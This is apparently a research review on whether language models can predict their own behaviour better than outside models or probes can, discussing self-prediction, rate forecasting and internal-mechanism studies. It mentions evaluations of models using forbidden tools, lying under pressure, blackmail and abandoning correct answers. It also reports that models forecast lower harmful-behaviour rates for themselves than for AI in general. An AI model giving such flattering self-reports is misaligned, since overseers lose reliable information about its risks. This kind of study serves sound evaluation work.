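Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by GPT-4o being worse at this kind of question or by Llama being easier to predict. Testing only GPT-4o's predictions of Llama would have left both explanations open. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points, and it had none on the sets of prompts used in training.

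The argument for privileged access starts from the fact that both forecasters saw the same examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so it should have learned at least as much from them as Llama did. Llama still predicts its own behaviour better, so it must be using information about itself that the examples don't contain.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that GPT-4o learned all it could about Llama from the training examples. Binder and colleagues tested this by varying the number of examples. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 30.8% accuracy after 1,000 examples, 35.2% after 10,000 and 35.1% after 30,000. The last figure is slightly higher than in the main comparison, but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

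The wording might also have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, because the questions asked what "you" would reply when the correct answer was another model's reply. Binder and colleagues changed the wording to "another model" in a test where GPT-4o predicted GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

### Shared biases

A model might predict itself best without any self-knowledge, because its prediction and its behaviour come from the same network with the same biases. Llama might ignore the words "Suppose you were asked", work out which animal comes next, and give its second letter. GPT-4o would do the same with its own choice of animal, so Llama would be better at predicting Llama. Similarly, if someone splits a dataset in half at random and fits both a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models will probably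 agree with each other more than with the logistic ones.

Binder and colleagues reply that this isn't automatic, because it mostly doesn't happen without training. Untrained GPT-4o's predictions matched its own behaviour 31% of the time and untrained Llama's behaviour 30% of the time. Refusals can't explain why these figures are so close, because a refusal counts as an error in both comparisons. Untrained Llama predicted its own behaviour somewhat better than GPT-4o's, but no more accurately than always guessing the most common answer would have. So the models had to learn something before their self-predictions became distinctive.

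The cross-trained models, which were trained to predict another model's behaviour, make it easier to see what was learned. Binder and colleagues compared every model's predictions with every model's actual replies, including the cross-trained models' own replies. The figures below are averages over all the prompts and properties, so they may differ slightly from the main results.

| Forecaster | Trained on examples of | Accuracy in predicting that model | Accuracy in predicting itself |
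|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 42% | 53% |

All nine cross-trained models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than that of the model they were trained to predict, by 8 to 15 points. GPT-4o, for example, was trained on thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour and none of its own, yet its predictions matched its own behaviour better. No other model predicted this GPT-4o's replies with more than 35% accuracy, so its result isn't explained by the fact that some fine-tuned models are easier for any model to predict.

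Llama learned to predict itself almost as well from examples of GPT-4o's behaviour as from examples of its own. Before this training, it predicted itself with 30% accuracy. Training on GPT-4o's behaviour raised this to 45%, and training on its own behaviour raised it to 49%. The comparison is rough because each kind of training also changed how Llama replied. But it suggests that training mainly taught Llama how to answer prediction questions, and that Llama based the content of its answers on what it would have replied.

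This is good evidence for self-simulation, arguably better than the cross-prediction gap. It also means the shared-bias objection is largely right about the mechanism. A model that works out its own answer and reports a property of it is simulating itself, whether or not it takes the word "suppose" into account. The remaining disagreement is about what to call this. Binder and colleagues call it introspection, because the model reports facts about itself that its training data don't imply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but does not treat results like these as showing any explicit awareness of their own processing.

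If GPT-4o mostly answered as itself, the more important consequence for forecasting is that its 31.8% reflects how often the two models happen to give similar replies as well as what 30,000 examples can teach about Llama. A different kind of outsider might have learned much more from those examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* makes a related point, that large differences between the models make the self-prediction advantage hard to interpret. Later cross-training tests in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found no consistent self-prediction advantage when the models had to predict how editing a prompt would affect their replies.

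### Predicting probabilities and changed behaviour

Self-simulation should preserve a model's uncertainty. Suppose, when asked for the next animal, a model outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicts the second letter of its reply by simulating that reply, it should output "a" about 70% of the time and "e" about 30%. The training examples contained only the most probable reply to each prompt, so the model couldn't have learned these proportions directly from them.

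Binder and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts, sampling 20 replies and 20 predictions for each. They measured the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. When Llama predicted the second letter of the animal it would name, the gap was about 23 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had a gap of 21.3 points. GPT-4o's predictions of itself also had smaller gaps than Llama's predictions of GPT-4o for all four properties tested.

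Llama's results were less consistent. After self-prediction training, its gap in predicting its ethical stance was 25.3 points, worse than GPT-4o's 19.5 and no better than before training. If Llama predicts the second letter of its reply by simulating the reply, it may not do this for every question, or it may simulate the reply correctly but misjudge which stance it represents.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts, and they used those prompts to check whether its self-predictions matched its new behaviour or its old behaviour.

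The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The difference was largest for ethical stance, where the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. When the behaviour on a yes-or-no question has changed, every prediction matches either the old or the new behaviour, so guessing would give 50% for each. A model that had memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

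The result was weaker for Llama. Overall, its predictions matched its new behaviour 30.4% of the time and its old behaviour 19.5% of the time, but when it predicted whether its answer would be among certain options, its predictions matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues used only 1,000 of Claude's replies because using more made the models lose their ability to predict themselves, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help.

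Neither experiment rules out the shared-bias explanation, because a model that simply answers the prompt and extracts a letter will also reproduce its own uncertainty, and its predictions will change when its behaviour does. The experiments do count against the idea that the model relies on a stored description of itself.

### Longer replies

Accuracy fell steeply after the first word of the reply. Trained Llama predicted its first word correctly 67.3% of the time, its second 12.2% and its third 6.1%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 61.6%, 15.1% and 8.6%. A fall like this would be expected if the models were simulating themselves, but it is not strong evidence of self-simulation, because later words vary more and are harder for any forecaster to predict.

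In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties that depend on much or all of a reply. These were the name of the main character in a story the model would write, the number of words in a reply, and whether a film review would be positive, negative or neutral. The models also had to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and whether an opinion in the prompt would bias their answer. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The poor results on word counts are consistent with the near-zero correlations that Dong and colleagues found when they asked smaller models to estimate the length of their replies.

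The most informative failure is that most models couldn't predict their own film reviews. A person who hates horror films can predict that they would review one badly without composing the review. A model with a usable summary of its own tastes should be able to do the same. The failure suggests that the models succeeded with short replies by computing the reply, not by using any broader knowledge of themselves.

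The training didn't carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the trained GPT-4o scored 0.48 overall, against 0.49 for a control model trained on similar tasks that didn't require self-prediction. The trained model did much better than the control (0.41 against 0.26) on a part of the test that required predicting its own tokens, but that part closely resembles the task it was trained on.

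### Which model the forecast describes

Fine-tuning a model to predict itself also changes how it behaves, so it may end up accurately predicting a version of itself that nobody uses. Binder and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by scoring each trained model against its own new behaviour. They also trained the outside model on that new behaviour, which should have helped it slightly.

The trained copy can still be used to forecast the original model, though sometimes less accurately than it forecasts itself. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, trained GPT-4o predicted itself with 50% accuracy and the original GPT-4o with 40%. For Llama, both figures were 49%. Both trained copies predicted the originals better than the originals had predicted themselves (31% for GPT-4o and 30% for Llama).

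Training can also make a model easier to predict without making it better at predicting. *Strangers to Themselves* found this in a test of discrimination in decisions. After self-prediction training, the models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did a forecast based only on the average behaviour of other models, because training made each model's behaviour more typical. Only improvement beyond that forecast's improvement counts as self-knowledge. In Binder and colleagues' study, the outside model had to predict the same fine-tuned model, so more typical behaviour would have helped it too. They also adjusted for a loss of variety in the replies, and the results held.

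Singh and colleagues raise a different concern: fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for the task that it didn't have before. They exclude fine-tuned models from their experiments for this reason. The concern matters little to an operator who only wants accurate forecasts, but it matters more for studies like Gondil's, in which the models weren't trained to predict their refusals. Binder and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to think that those models were simulating themselves.

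### What a probe would add

Binder and colleagues showed that Llama predicts its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does, but GPT-4o was given only the prompts and examples of Llama's behaviour. They did not train a probe on Llama's hidden states. Another predictor with access to Llama's activations might have done as well as Llama, or better.

An outsider with the model's weights would certainly do better on many of Binder and colleagues' questions. They had the models always choose the most probable token, so the outsider could run Llama once on the original prompt and see how its reply begins. This would usually reveal the first word or the second character. Trained Llama predicted its own first word correctly only 67.3% of the time, so about a third of its predictions were wrong about something that one ordinary forward pass would usually have shown.

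A trained probe would be more useful for properties that the first token doesn't settle, such as the second word, the sentiment of a review or the correctness of an answer after some explanation. Llama has open weights, so researchers could run the self-trained version on the original prompts, without the hypothetical question, and record the hidden state at the last token. They could then train a probe for each property on the examples Llama learned from and test it on the same six new sets of prompts. The new prompts might be difficult for the probes, as an unfamiliar dataset was for those of Chrabąszcz and colleagues.

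If the probe were as accurate as Llama's self-predictions, Llama's advantage would hold only over predictors, such as GPT-4o, without access to its activations. If both failed on film reviews, the most likely explanation would be that nothing in Llama determines a review's sentiment before Llama starts writing it.

A second probe, trained on another model's hidden states for the same prompts, would show how much of the first probe's success came from the prompt alone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this comparison for one behaviour, whether a model will answer a question correctly. When two models tend to get the same questions right, a probe on either model's hidden states can forecast both, which hides any advantage of using a model's own states. The paper therefore looks at questions where the models differ in correctness. On the factual ones, probes on a model's own states forecast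 its correctness better than probes on other models' states. On maths questions they had no advantage, and on one set of problems, GSM1K, the probes on other models' states mostly did better.

Llama's hidden states could therefore contain information about Llama that no other model's hidden states would, at least on some topics. *Masked by Consensus* compares only probes, so it can't show whether a model uses that information when it predicts itself. Comparing the accuracy of all the forecasters in one experiment might not show this either, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks instead for computation that a model's decision and its self-report share.

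## Whether an outsider with the same record predicts as well

Binder and colleagues asked models about their replies to single prompts. A developer often wants to know something broader, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, tests whether models can forecast such rates in their own behaviour, and outside models with the same information predicted them at least as well.

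### Asking about rates

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. Three use MMLU exam questions to measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another, and how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it. A fourth, DiscrimEval, measures how an applicant's demographics affect decisions such as loans and parole. The remaining five cover using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's policy, passing the airline's customer to a human, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail.

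Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of abandoned answers, for example, each MMLU subject is a condition, and the model answers 20 questions in each. The forecaster predicts a rate for each subject. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. Predicting the same rate for every subject scores 0. The headline figures average these scores over evaluations and models. The models were six small or mid-size models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of which ran with and without reasoning.

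Rates measured on so few questions are noisy, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. To estimate the highest possible score, Blandfort and Pawar simulated each measurement twice and took the square root of the correlation between the two runs. If that correlation is 0.64, for instance, the estimate is 0.8.

In the simplest version, the researchers describe a situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such situations it would take a given action. In a second version, they first show the model its own measured rates for other conditions. In a third, they show it the exact test questions, have it forecast its own outcome on each, and average the forecasts. The table gives the correlations.

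| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |
| The model's measured history | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |

Even when the models were given the exact questions, their forecasts reached a median of only 27% of the ceiling. They did no better when forecasting for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the noise.

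The +0.04 probably understates how well the models could have predicted. On the test of forbidden tools, every model answered 0 for every condition, and a constant answer scores 0 whatever information the model has. When the models were asked instead which of two described situations would make the action more likely, the correlation was +0.22. Adding the exact questions to this paired version left the correlation at +0.22. So the rise from +0.04 to +0.24 may be due as much to the models no longer answering 0 every time as to the extra information.

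Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI in general. The difference was 15 percentage points with a description and 9 points with the exact questions. On the forbidden-tools test, their forecasts from a description were 42 points too low on average. An operator who has to ask a model about harmful behaviour would therefore get a less biased estimate by asking about AI in general.

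### The same history, read by another model

Claude Sonnet 4 forecast the models' behaviour from their histories better than the models did themselves, reaching +0.28 compared with +0.19 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.19). A model with privileged access to its own behaviour should be able to do better than an outsider with the same record, because it can combine the record with something the outsider lacks. The models' forecasts did improve when they saw their own history, but this shows only that the history is informative, since an outsider can read it too.

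Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be better than many of these models at extrapolating from a list of rates. A model could then have some private information and still lose. Blandfort and Pawar dealt with this by having the six smaller models read one another's histories on five evaluations, which gives 36 pairings. Let r(A, B) be the correlation when model A reads model B's history and forecasts B's other rates. The advantage of being the subject is

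average of r(A, A) − average of r(A, B) for B ≠ A.

Every model is both a reader and a subject, so a skilful reader or an easily predicted subject should not produce an advantage. The first average was +0.24 and the second +0.25, and no single evaluation showed an advantage above 0.02. This is better evidence against privileged access than the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, but it covers only the smaller models and Blandfort and Pawar's development data.

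The +0.35 for the other models' averaged answers is less informative, because averaging about ten forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. On the exact questions, a model's answers correlated +0.27 with its own rates and +0.25 with other models' rates.

The development data contain some signs of self-simulation. When models saw the exact exam questions and forecast the accuracy of another named model, their forecasts matched their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). GPT-4o did the same after training on Llama's behaviour. But even on these questions, the models' advantage in predicting themselves almost disappeared in the final test.

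### How much was there to know?

If all models behaved alike, no model could know anything about itself that didn't also apply to the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with

share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share would be 0.56.

The figure was about 0.04 for accuracy on MMLU, because models find the same subjects hard. A model's failure to beat outsiders there therefore means little. The figure was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, but the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee. DiscrimEval is the best test of the nine, because its decisions are single yes-or-no answers that vary a good deal between models, and the model sees the whole question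 in advance. On DiscrimEval, the model's forecasts for itself and for AI in general both scored +0.26.

The models' forecasts contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not. Forecasts from the exact questions had a correlation of +0.12 with the part of a model's behaviour that other models' measured rates could not predict. The correlation was +0.15 on DiscrimEval and +0.21 on the test of abandoned answers. This could come from self-knowledge or from features of the questions that an outside reader would notice. Frontier models did not forecast themselves detectably better from a description than smaller models did, but the confidence interval (−0.12 to +0.17) is too wide to exclude a modest improvement.

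Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found a similar result for a record of right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to forecast, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's forecasts were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been about as accurate. If neither model beats the base rate, their similar accuracy is little evidence for or against privileged access.

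A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues is more useful to an operator. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once, and it judged each model's answers more accurately than versions trained on the same total amount of data from that model alone, by 2.2 percentage points on average. These judges could read the answers, so they were not forecasting, but the result suggests that an outsider can learn about one model from the records of others.

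### Judgements about language

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, takes its record of behaviour directly from the model's probabilities. The study used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A model's direct preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is

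log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Its stated preference comes from asking something like "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

Song, Hu and Mahowald then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so to account for this they included near-twins, which were copies of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random starting points. Privileged access would make a model's stated preferences match its own direct preferences more closely than this similarity predicts.

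They found no such effect. On 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed, the correlations were never above 0.25, even within a single model. Models matched themselves no better than they matched their near-twins, and only 0.03 better than they matched unrelated models. Once the regression controlled for how similar two models' direct preferences were, the match within a model was slightly weaker than expected. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continued a text, with 1,000 items in each of four datasets, and again found no advantage.

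The questions, however, are about English rather than the model itself. A model might correctly call an unusual sentence grammatical while giving it a low probability, so its answer should differ from its own probabilities in that case. This objection is weaker for two of the word-prediction datasets, which consist of nonsense sentences and random words. These have no correct continuation, yet the models' answers still didn't favour their own probabilities. So the study gives good evidence that models don't use their own probabilities when they judge language, but it doesn't show whether they could if asked to.

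### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues define introspection as requiring an advantage over third parties. They tested whether models can tell their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely. Earlier researchers had considered a model to be showing a simple form of introspection when it correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written.

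Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature.

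In a second study, each of the four models read sentences that all four had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, along with a description of the original request. Models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than other models reading the same text, and no model did better than chance.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because forecasters who are all guessing will do equally well even if one of them has better access. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about. The system applies it after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the model's hidden states can reflect it only through the words already chosen. A model could still have had an advantage, since it can compute how improbable those words were under its own predictions, but the answers seem to have followed the style of the sentence instead.

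### Why other tests favour the model

All this is compatible with the positive result for trained models, in which Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted it. Neither Song and colleagues nor Song, Hu and Mahowald trained models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models had little success at it before this training.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on 30,000 examples of the kind Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its replies to new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts of rates from a description rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that training can teach a model to report what it computes in a forward pass, which includes its reply to a single prompt but not how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations.

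That can't be the whole explanation. With the exact questions, the model forecasts its outcome on one item at a time, and these forecasts barely improved either (they rose from +0.45 to +0.50 for Llama and fell for two of the other models). Learning to report the second word of a reply doesn't seem to teach a model to report whether it would give in to a user.

Training directly on rates worked better. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to forecast how much their answers lean towards "yes" on different kinds of question. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts for new kinds of question correlated 0.76 with its behaviour. Training also changed that behaviour, so the forecasts made afterwards correlated 0.95 with the old behaviour but only 0.85 with the new. Training an outside model on the same record would show whether Qwen had any advantage in learning to make these forecasts.

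The choice of outsider also matters. To find out how much of Llama's advantage came from its differences from GPT-4o, one could train a near-twin of a model on examples of that model's behaviour. If the twin predicted the model as well as the model predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

Some studies of explanations do find that a model has an advantage over outsiders. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanation of an answer helped a predictor forecast its behaviour more than an explanation by a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the outside explainer was stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models described their own internal features better than more capable models did. Both studies concern a particular answer or computation, and a model's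 own processing is more likely to help with those than with a general rate.

### A probe as the outsider

All the outsiders in the rate, language and temperature studies worked from text or published rates. A tie with them shows that self-prediction added nothing to what an outsider could infer, but the model's hidden states may still contain more information. A probe reads those states directly, which makes it a stronger outsider that could beat both self-prediction and the outsiders in these studies.

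To forecast rates, a probe would have to predict the answer to each test question separately, using the hidden state just before the answer, and the researcher would average the predictions for each condition. Blandfort and Pawar name a linear probe as the natural next experiment, since it could distinguish information the model lacks from information it has but doesn't express. An outside text classifier should get the same labelled answers as the probe.

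The gain over a text-only outsider may be small. In *Masked by Consensus*, models agreed on about 80% of factual questions. On the factual questions where they differed, probing a model's own states instead of another model's gave an advantage of only about 5%.

Reading hidden states does not always help an outside predictor either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside model a transcript and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. The predictor could also use one of three tools that translate the target's hidden states into words. None of the tools improved its forecasts for either of two target models. When the edited feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's translations stated this in only 0.6% of cases. Unlike a probe, these tools were not trained on labelled outcomes of such edits, and the hidden states came from the original prompt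 rather than the edited one.

A good probe would also make it harder to claim privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition, which compares a model's self-reports with third-party methods that need no more computation. Their example is a model that reports something a third party could find only with a probe that needs a lot of computation. Once trained, a linear probe takes no more computation to use than self-prediction. But collecting the labels can take thousands of runs, and the definition excludes third parties with "special knowledge of the situation". Whether a trained probe is a fair competitor depends on whether collecting its training data counts towards its computation, or having that data counts as special knowledge.

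## Whether the decision and the self-report use the same internal computation

Comparing a model's self-predictions with those of outsiders shows how accurate the model is, but not how it makes its predictions. Suppose a model says it would refuse to explain how to pick a lock. It may have worked out its reply and recognised a refusal, or it may have recalled a fact about itself from training, such as that it refuses requests about break-ins. Binder and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions changed with it, which is evidence against recall for short replies. Other researchers have looked for more direct evidence inside models.

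### Learning preferences and reporting them

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau, calls a self-report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A report can be accurate without being grounded. To study the difference, they trained open models to choose on behalf of invented characters, for example between two washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character has a weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, such as noise and price. The value of an option x to the character is

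U(x) = Σ p_i · (x_i − min_i)/(max_i − min_i),

where p_i is the weight on attribute i, x_i is the option's score on it, and min_i and max_i are the ends of its range. The training examples show which option the character prefers but never state the weights. The weights are random, so common sense doesn't help a model guess them.

In a separate conversation, the model sees a pair of options and reports how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained the model's choices. They call the correlation between the two sets of weights "faithfulness".

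Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it learned to report. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the character's true weights, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training data contained no self-reports. The 1,000-step version resembles Agarwal's models, which followed a rule they could almost never state. But longer training might not have helped those models. The four smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest but never reported faithfully on what they had learned, and the researchers had picked the 32B model's training settings partly for faithfulness.

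Removing the trained weights layer by layer also showed that the preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the 3,000-step version than in the 1,000-step version. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for its existing language machinery to use. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and reported its preferences poorly when they trained all of them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful, while training only later layers left faithfulness at zero or below. This is stronger evidence than the change during training in the larger model, because the researchers controlled which layers could learn the preferences.

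### Measuring what the two tasks share

To measure shared computation, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained pairs of small adapters (sets of added weights). They trained both adapters in a pair on the same data for a new character, one on top of the 1,000-step model and the other on top of the 3,000-step model. In each of the 32 pairs they kept, both adapters led to accurate choices, but faithfulness was below 0.3 on the earlier model and above 0.9 on the later one.

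They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributes to choosing and to reporting. They turned the adapter up from off to fully on in small steps. At each step, they multiplied each part's output by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that output, and they averaged the results. This gives one list of scores for decisions, a_D, and another for reports, a_R. The similarity between them is

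(a_D · a_R)/(|a_D| |a_R|),

which is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful ones, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

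These scores only estimate the effect of removing a part, so the researchers also turned parts off. They kept the weight matrices that mattered most to one task, turned off the rest of the adapter, and tested the model on the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

The measure is much better at separating groups than at judging a single model. The scores had standard deviations of 0.26 for faithful models and 0.10 for unfaithful ones. If both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time, and one in six faithful models would score below the unfaithful average.

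A more serious problem is that every faithful adapter was attached to the 3,000-step model and every unfaithful one to the 1,000-step model, so the underlying model's longer training could explain some of the gap. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau avoided this problem in another test by comparing 100 characters within the 1,000-step model. Characters with more similar scores had more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness.

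The experiments still make it less likely that the faithful models rely on a self-description stored separately from whatever drives their choices. They don't show that the models rerun a decision to report on it. A model can say that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise using only the stored weight on noise, without comparing two washing machines. That weight may be knowledge about Samsa rather than about the model, just as a person who had memorised Samsa's tastes could use the same memory to shop for him and to describe him.

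Singh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. They consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that training could have taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it then retrieves when asked.

Training a model directly on self-reports may make ungrounded reports more likely. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning led to "causal bypass", where a report relies on a signal correlated with its subject but has no causal connection to the subject itself. For instance, a model might learn to forecast refusals from the word "lock" when something else about the request determines whether it refuses. Reports were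 more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data, when Tang and colleagues altered internal values and trained the model to report the altered ones. Binder and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, so their models could have learned such shortcuts, although nobody has shown that they did.

### A benchmark of models' knowledge of their own policies

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even without training, and propose an internal mechanism for one kind of prediction. The π stands for a model's policy, the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs for each input. The paper calls a model introspective about a property of its policy if it can state that property accurately without written reasoning. The benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and the table gives the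 range of scores for ten models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word of the reply it would give | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict the probabilities it would give two actions after written reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt recognition | Pick which of several paraphrased prompts led to its reply | 36–61% |
| Clues | Guess a secret word from clues it wrote in another conversation | 91–99% |

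Only the word-prediction and dilemma tasks require a forecast. The prompt-recognition scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes a choice among five prompts, but its printed instructions list three. Chance would be 20% with five prompts and 33% with three, so the weakest model's 36% may be barely better than guessing. The clue task provides little evidence about self-knowledge, since a good clue should work for any reader.

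Across the benchmark, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test than Binder and colleagues' comparison because the outside models had no examples of the behaviour they were predicting. The same objection about shared biases applies to both. Naphade and colleagues don't compare the models with a base-rate predictor or with near-twins.

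They suggest that models learn to predict themselves as a by-product of ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. When they asked what the first or second word of its reply to a question would be, the model tended to answer correctly, though no training example had asked this. But they allowed it to answer only with words from the list. Training had linked each question to a word, and the model may have produced that word regardless of what they asked about the question. They could test this by asking for something unrelated, such as a word that describes the question's topic.

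### Attention diffusion

For each of 196 dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues had models reason in writing ten times and averaged the probabilities that they then gave to the two actions. They compared this average with the model's prediction of it and with a direct answer to the dilemma, both given without reasoning. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

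KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is 0 when they are identical. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its direct answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to what it would decide after reasoning.

A model could also get this result by being less decisive. If its reasoned answer is 60–40 and its direct answer is 95–5, the divergence is 0.56. A constant forecast of 50–50 for every dilemma would have a divergence of only 0.02 here, despite using no information about the case or the model. The comparison therefore needs a constant forecast as a baseline.

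Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism by giving Qwen3-32B the same dilemmas. They translated the last token's hidden state into scores for "A" and "B" at each layer, and found that the prediction run and the direct-answer run separated at layer 60. They then examined that layer's attention, the weights that determine how much a token draws on itself and each earlier token. In their example, the last token put a weight of 0.059 on itself in the direct run and 0.008 in the prediction run, where the rest was spread more widely. They call this attention diffusion. Copying the prediction run's attention pattern into the direct run reproduced 23.9% of the difference in scores.

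Across the dilemmas as a whole, attention was more spread out in the prediction runs. Its entropy was 0.53 higher on average, a difference far too consistent to be chance. If the paper uses natural logarithms, that is like spreading attention evenly over 1.7 times as many tokens. But the prediction prompt has several extra sentences of instructions, so the model has more tokens to attend to. A prompt of the same length that asked what another model would decide could show whether the effect has anything to do with self-prediction.

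Attention diffusion also doesn't show whether the decision and the self-report share a computation. It is a difference between predicting a decision and answering directly, whereas self-simulation would make the prediction run resemble the reasoning run. Naphade and colleagues suggest that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis, like the one in written reasoning, but they didn't compare the model's internal computation in the two runs.

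### Privileged access without a monitor

A self-report could clearly share its computation with the decision and still not meet Singh and colleagues' criteria. Besides privileged access, they require second-order computation, which means that the model also represents something about its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its hidden states without monitoring them. Self-simulation doesn't require such monitoring either, so Binder and colleagues' results bear only on privileged access.

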